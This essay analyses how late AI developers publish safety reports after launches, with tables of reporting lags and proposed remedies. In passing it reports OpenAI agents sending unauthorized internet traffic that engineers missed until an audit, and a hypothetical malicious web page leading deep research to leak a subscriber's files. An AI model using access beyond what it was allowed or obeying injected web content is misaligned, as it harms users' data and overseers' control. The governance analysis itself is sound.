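That argument fails when a developer lets people download a model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. Such a release is close to the "irreversible and irretrievable commitment" that the Ninth Circuit said must come after the assessment. In April 2026, Meta hoped to release the weights of later Muse models, though it had found that Muse Spark was probably high risk without its safeguards. A public comment period would be most valuable before an irreversible decision like that one, and would be worth a few weeks' delay.

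## What the cases show about speed and the cost of late disclosure

The table compares eleven AI launches from 2025 and 2026, with any reason the company gave for publishing late.

| Model | First public availability | First safety report | Reporting lag | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days | Only $200-a-month subscribers had access |
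| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | Still growing | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | None known |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 0 days | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 0 days | – |
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | April 28, 2026 | 20 days (0 if the launch-day summary counts) | None known |
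| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 0 days | – |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 days | None known |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 0 days | – |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12 to 17, 2026 | 0 to 5 days | – |

Critics had already singled out most of the late reports, so the table can't show how common lateness is. But Google, OpenAI and Meta each published a late report and then, within a year, a release-day report for a newer model. The reasons Google and OpenAI gave for the delays were mainly about whether a report was due yet, not how long one takes to write.

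### Lags compared with a model's time as the newest

A three-week wait matters more if the developer replaces the model after a month than if it keeps the model for a year. One way to account for this is to divide the lag by the number of days the model was its developer's newest. Meta's Muse Spark had no full report for 20 of its 92 days as the newest model, or 22 percent, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had no card for 6 of its 35 days, or 17 percent. The two lags are much closer by this measure than in days.

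The result depends on what counts as a replacement. Google's 22-day lag for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 52 percent of the 42 days before it released a revised version, but 9 percent of the 238 days before Gemini 3 Pro.

The measure also gives every day equal weight. SpaceXAI doubled users' allowance for the first week of Grok 4.6, as Cursor had for Grok 4.5, so the days without a card may have been unusually busy. But people often keep using a model after a newer one comes out, and for them the report was missing for a smaller share of the time. The measure also ignores how many people were affected. Deep research had a small group of paying users in its first weeks, while Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions. A company could also improve its percentage just by releasing new models less often.

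### Competition

Developers compete for customers, and finishing a report can delay a launch. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days to examine a new model, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved complained of less thorough testing and too few resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

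The financial pressure has grown since then. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to sell a finished model without delay.

Competition is a good explanation for launching early but a weaker one for launching without a report. Staff can write much of the report while the last tests are running. If they need another week to finish it, delaying the launch hurts the company mainly because its rivals don't have to wait, so a deadline that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage. Bommasani and colleagues point out that seat belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones. They also acknowledge that computing technology, unlike cars, is hard to regulate within one territory.

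In 2026, some leading companies accepted much longer delays than a report would require. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported slowing down, at least in principle. The same month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, described the decision as part of a wider push to let safety measures catch up with increasingly autonomous systems. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) described the release as canceled.

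In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in releasing a model, which is as long as xAI took to publish its card for Grok 4. A company that can hold back a model for that long can also wait a few days to finish a report.

A company that is trying to catch up may find it harder to wait. Johnson reports that even Anthropic urged federal pauses in AI training when it announced its delay, which suggests that it doesn't want to slow down alone.

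### Tests that run up to the launch

A developer wants its published results to describe the version people will use, and that version may be ready only shortly before launch. SpaceXAI wrote in the Grok 4.5 card that it had tested the final deployed version unless it stated otherwise. If the company finished that version only days before July 8, it may not have been able to shorten the six-day lag much without delaying the launch.

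But SpaceXAI chose the launch date. If some safety results are missing on that day, a developer can wait for them or publish the ones it has. If it has none, it is releasing the model without knowing how safe it is.

Companies also seem to prioritize some results over others. In its launch post for Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI gave scores on ten capability benchmarks and compared them with rival models' scores on all ten. It described its "widest-ever suite of pre-deployment testing" but gave no safety figures. The model card may have been available elsewhere that day, but the post could have included a line or two from it.

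Short test periods limit what a launch-day report can contain. Publishing the report later doesn't solve this, because tests that a company runs after launch can't inform its decision to launch. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times needed more time before the release.

### Reports on an outdated version

A report can go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies can change how a model behaves by retraining it, adjusting a filter, rewriting its standing instructions or sending some requests to a different model. Users may never know about a change if the company doesn't announce it.

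Seven of the nine companies published safety figures, and six compared one version with another. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report. Only two listed in one place which dated version each general model name currently referred to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used one model name since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

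One researcher scored the companies from public documents and ordinary access, and a colleague checked the evidence. The study therefore measures what companies disclose, not how often they make hidden changes. Still, its findings are a weak reason to delay a report, because one published three weeks after launch will also go out of date unless the developer has stopped changing the model by then. Readers would gain more from an exact version number in the report and a dated notice whenever that version changes.

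### Staff time and previews

The people who write safety reports may also have to test the next model. Mowshowitz made this allowance for OpenAI when it released GPT-4.1 two days before o3. By September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026). Agents can run tests and draft tables, but people still have to decide what the results mean. Faster research also creates more models to report on, so agents may save less staff time than readers would expect from that figure.

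Meta's record is better evidence that the workload is manageable. Meta had a report of more than 110 pages ready when it released Muse Spark 1.1, 72 days after the date on its first long report.

Google defended its preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a way to learn from users. Public use does reveal faults that a developer has missed, such as Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions. But users can still give feedback after reading about a model's known weaknesses, and they will waste less time rediscovering them. A preview is a good reason to label a report provisional and set a date for the next version. Publishing nothing is easier to defend for a small trial in which everyone has agreed to be a tester.

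### Sensitive findings

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that security and competition can be reasons to limit disclosure. They suggest that in some cases a developer should share information only with a government agency or a trusted auditor.

Delaying publication of a sensitive finding helps only if publishing it will become less dangerous with time. When a tester discovers a way around a filter, it makes sense to keep the method private until the developer has fixed the filter. Waiting three weeks does not make it safer to publish that a model is good at hacking, and attackers with access to the model can discover this for themselves in the meantime. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level, and the public knew of the rating within days after the rollout began. A developer can disclose a conclusion like that on release day and leave out the details an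 attacker could use.

### What users and businesses lose

*Model Drop*, a newsletter post written the day after Grok 4.5 came out, noted that xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and 4.1 but not yet for the new model. SpaceXAI later published a card warning that Grok 4.5 was not intended to make high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight and expert checks. A law firm choosing a model in the first week would have wanted to read the warning before signing up.

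Some employees may have used Grok 4.5 without choosing it, because an employer or software supplier had switched it on. The card lists the model as the default in SpaceXAI's add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel, and as available through business platforms such as Snowflake and Databricks. In such cases, it was the employer or supplier who needed the report on time.

A late report still helps people who adopt the model afterwards, and early customers can use it to reconsider their decision, but it can't undo what they did in the meantime. If a malicious web page had already caused deep research to leak a subscriber's files, the warning in the system card came too late to prevent the leak.

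How much a late safety report matters depends on whether an earlier one would have changed anyone's decision, and for most Muse Spark users it probably wouldn't have. Late disclosure mainly hurts the minority with sensitive data or a dangerous use to worry about, and businesses that choose a model for thousands of other people.

### What happens to outside checking

Outsiders can check a late report almost as well as a punctual one if the model is still in use. But they have less time to do it, and some companies replace their models so quickly that a delay of a few weeks takes up much of the time available. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that inspecting a system after its developer has replaced it is "formal governance without effective control". This is slightly too strong for closely related models. SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to generate training examples for Grok 4.6, so a fault in the older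 model could have carried over to the newer one.

A safety report published on time may still be checked late. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no such tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project said has no assessment for loss of control.

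The accusation became public 80 days after the GPT-5.6 preview began and less than two weeks after GPT-6 Astra's debut. By then OpenAI had released two newer versions with the same gap in their cards. If OpenAI had also published the first card three weeks late, critics would have had even less time before the next release.

A company with full access can also be slow to recognize a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Outsiders have less information and sometimes less freedom to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage independent evaluation.

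Lawmakers lose the least from late disclosure, because evidence that arrives three weeks late is still useful for a law that takes a year to write. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's law partly as a way to gather evidence for future policy, since governments may choose the wrong rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait.

### The release decision and proof of testing

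A safety report published on or after launch day can't influence the launch, so publishing later than that day loses less than critics sometimes suggest. The delay matters when a developer expands access after launch. SpaceXAI planned to bring Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps and to X later, so critics who read the July 14 card could still have objected before then. Meta was adding Muse Spark to its largest apps in the weeks after April 8, and each week without the full report let it expand access before outsiders knew how much depended on its safeguards.

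A deadline may also affect a company's staff. If they know that a bad result will appear beside the launch announcement, they have a reason to fix the problem first or argue for a delay. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company determined to launch could choose gentler wording. In February, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its ambiguous safeguard rules before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). A company that expects such objections can deal with them while it can still change the launch.

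Publishing a report by release day also proves that its results existed by then, which publishing it later does not. There were doubts about when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities, and Google could have settled them by giving the dates.

Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how long outside testers had access to a model before deployment and how deep that access was. A developer can add this information later, but readers then have to trust its memory or its records. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about a similar problem inside companies. If someone logs an objection only after the decision, the log is evidence that managers heard it, but not that it could have changed the decision.

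### Models that people can download

The case for an early report is strongest when a developer releases a model's weights, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the fault have no reason to install it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that developers can add safeguards long after deployment, but that safeguards work best when in place at release.

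The usual argument about outdated versions is also weakest for models that people can download. A downloaded file doesn't change unless its owner changes it, so a report on that file stays accurate. People do modify downloaded models, sometimes to remove the safeguards, but no report on the original could cover every modification, however late it came out.

Outside checks tend to come after copies of a model have spread. The American government finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released it for download. Developers' own documents are also uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 99.6 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a model card, but only about three-quarters had fields specifically about safety. Many of those 500 are probably small models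 that pose little danger. For a model as capable as Muse Spark, which Meta considered high risk without its safeguards, a report published a day after the weights would be too late to prevent the worst misuse.

### Whether deadlines produce thin reports

A company can meet a strict deadline by publishing less. But incomplete reports were common before California's deadline existed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical topics in more than 90 percent of them, while safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half.

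Among the launches in the table, the late reports were no more thorough than the punctual ones. Google took 22 days to publish a card with no dangerous-capability results. SpaceXAI took six days to publish one that was mostly about coding, office work and research. OpenAI's same-day card for GPT-5.3-Codex was detailed enough for critics to base a legal argument on it. Well-prepared companies probably publish reports that are both punctual and thorough, so the deadline itself may do little to make reports more thorough.

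The worry is more serious where the law requires little. Under California's rule, a large developer can meet the deadline with a few pages of summaries. Even a long report published on time can omit something the company has promised, as OpenAI's cards did with risk tiers. A deadline should therefore come with a list of minimum contents. Lawmakers could keep that list short, since a company under time pressure is more likely to get five required results right than fifty.

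### Research on timing

No published study appears to have measured what changes when a safety report comes out earlier or later. The closest evidence concerns whether documentation has any effect. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers at Stanford University and Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They found a moderate link between adding the cards and a rise in weekly downloads. This suggests that some users read documentation, or at least prefer models that have it, and that developers have a commercial reason to publish it. The finding doesn't show whether anyone used the models more safely.

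Researchers could now study timing directly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) calculates how many days after a model's release an outside evaluation of it first appears online. Comparing those figures for models with prompt and late safety reports would show whether outside evaluations appear sooner when the developer publishes sooner. The comparison would have to account for each model's popularity, because researchers study well-known models sooner. Until someone does this work, the case for any particular deadline rests on individual launches and on reasoning about who needs the information and when.

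### Comparing the remedies

Four changes could reduce the harm from late reports without requiring every developer to finish a long document before every launch.

| Remedy | Launch it would have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary on release day, full report later | Grok 4.5, which came out with no safety results | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Standing report with a short update for each model | GPT-4.1, which OpenAI compared with o3 only a month later | Misleading if the new model is very different |
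| Dated test logs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose cards gave no test dates | Shows when tests took place, not how good they were |
| Short notice period before release | GPT-5.3-Codex, which critics challenged within five days | Delays some launches and alerts rivals |

A summary is the easiest remedy and gives users some information on release day. Its value depends on what the company must include. In its April 8 post, Meta wrote that it tracked how often attempts to break Muse Spark's rules succeeded, but it didn't give a success rate until it published the full report. A rule could require summaries to include the worst result in each area, the level of risk without safeguards and a date for the full report.

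A standing report saves the most work for developers that release models often. Meta came close to this with its shorter report on Muse Spark's Contemplating mode. It is hard to decide when a short update is no longer enough. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers: a change in what the model can do, a measurable shift in how it behaves, and a change to a component such as a filter. The third would include safeguard changes that California's phrase "substantially modified version" might not cover.

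Of the four remedies, only dated logs would show whether a company tested before it decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep the raw logs and timestamps and audit a sample of decisions, while the public gets a summary. Until such a supervisor exists, a developer could include the start and end dates of each main test in its report. This would take an hour or so and reveal nothing useful to an attacker. A dishonest company could give false dates, but its staff or outside testers might expose it.

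A notice period helps outsiders most but also burdens developers most, so it should apply to few launches. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) raised the question of whether reports should be due some days or weeks before or after deployment, or when a model crosses a capability or risk threshold, which may be harder to define. The two approaches work well together. A developer could publish on release day for most models, and two weeks earlier if it was about to release the weights of a highly capable model or had given a model a higher risk rating than it had given any earlier one. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.6 would probably not have needed the two weeks' notice, but GPT-5.3-Codex would have.

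A company loses the least by publishing safety information early when it has already announced a delay. Anthropic's rivals have known since November 30 that a new model is coming and that it will not arrive for at least six weeks. If Anthropic published a draft report on the model's abilities during that time and added the safeguard results at launch, outsiders would get several weeks to prepare without further delaying the release.
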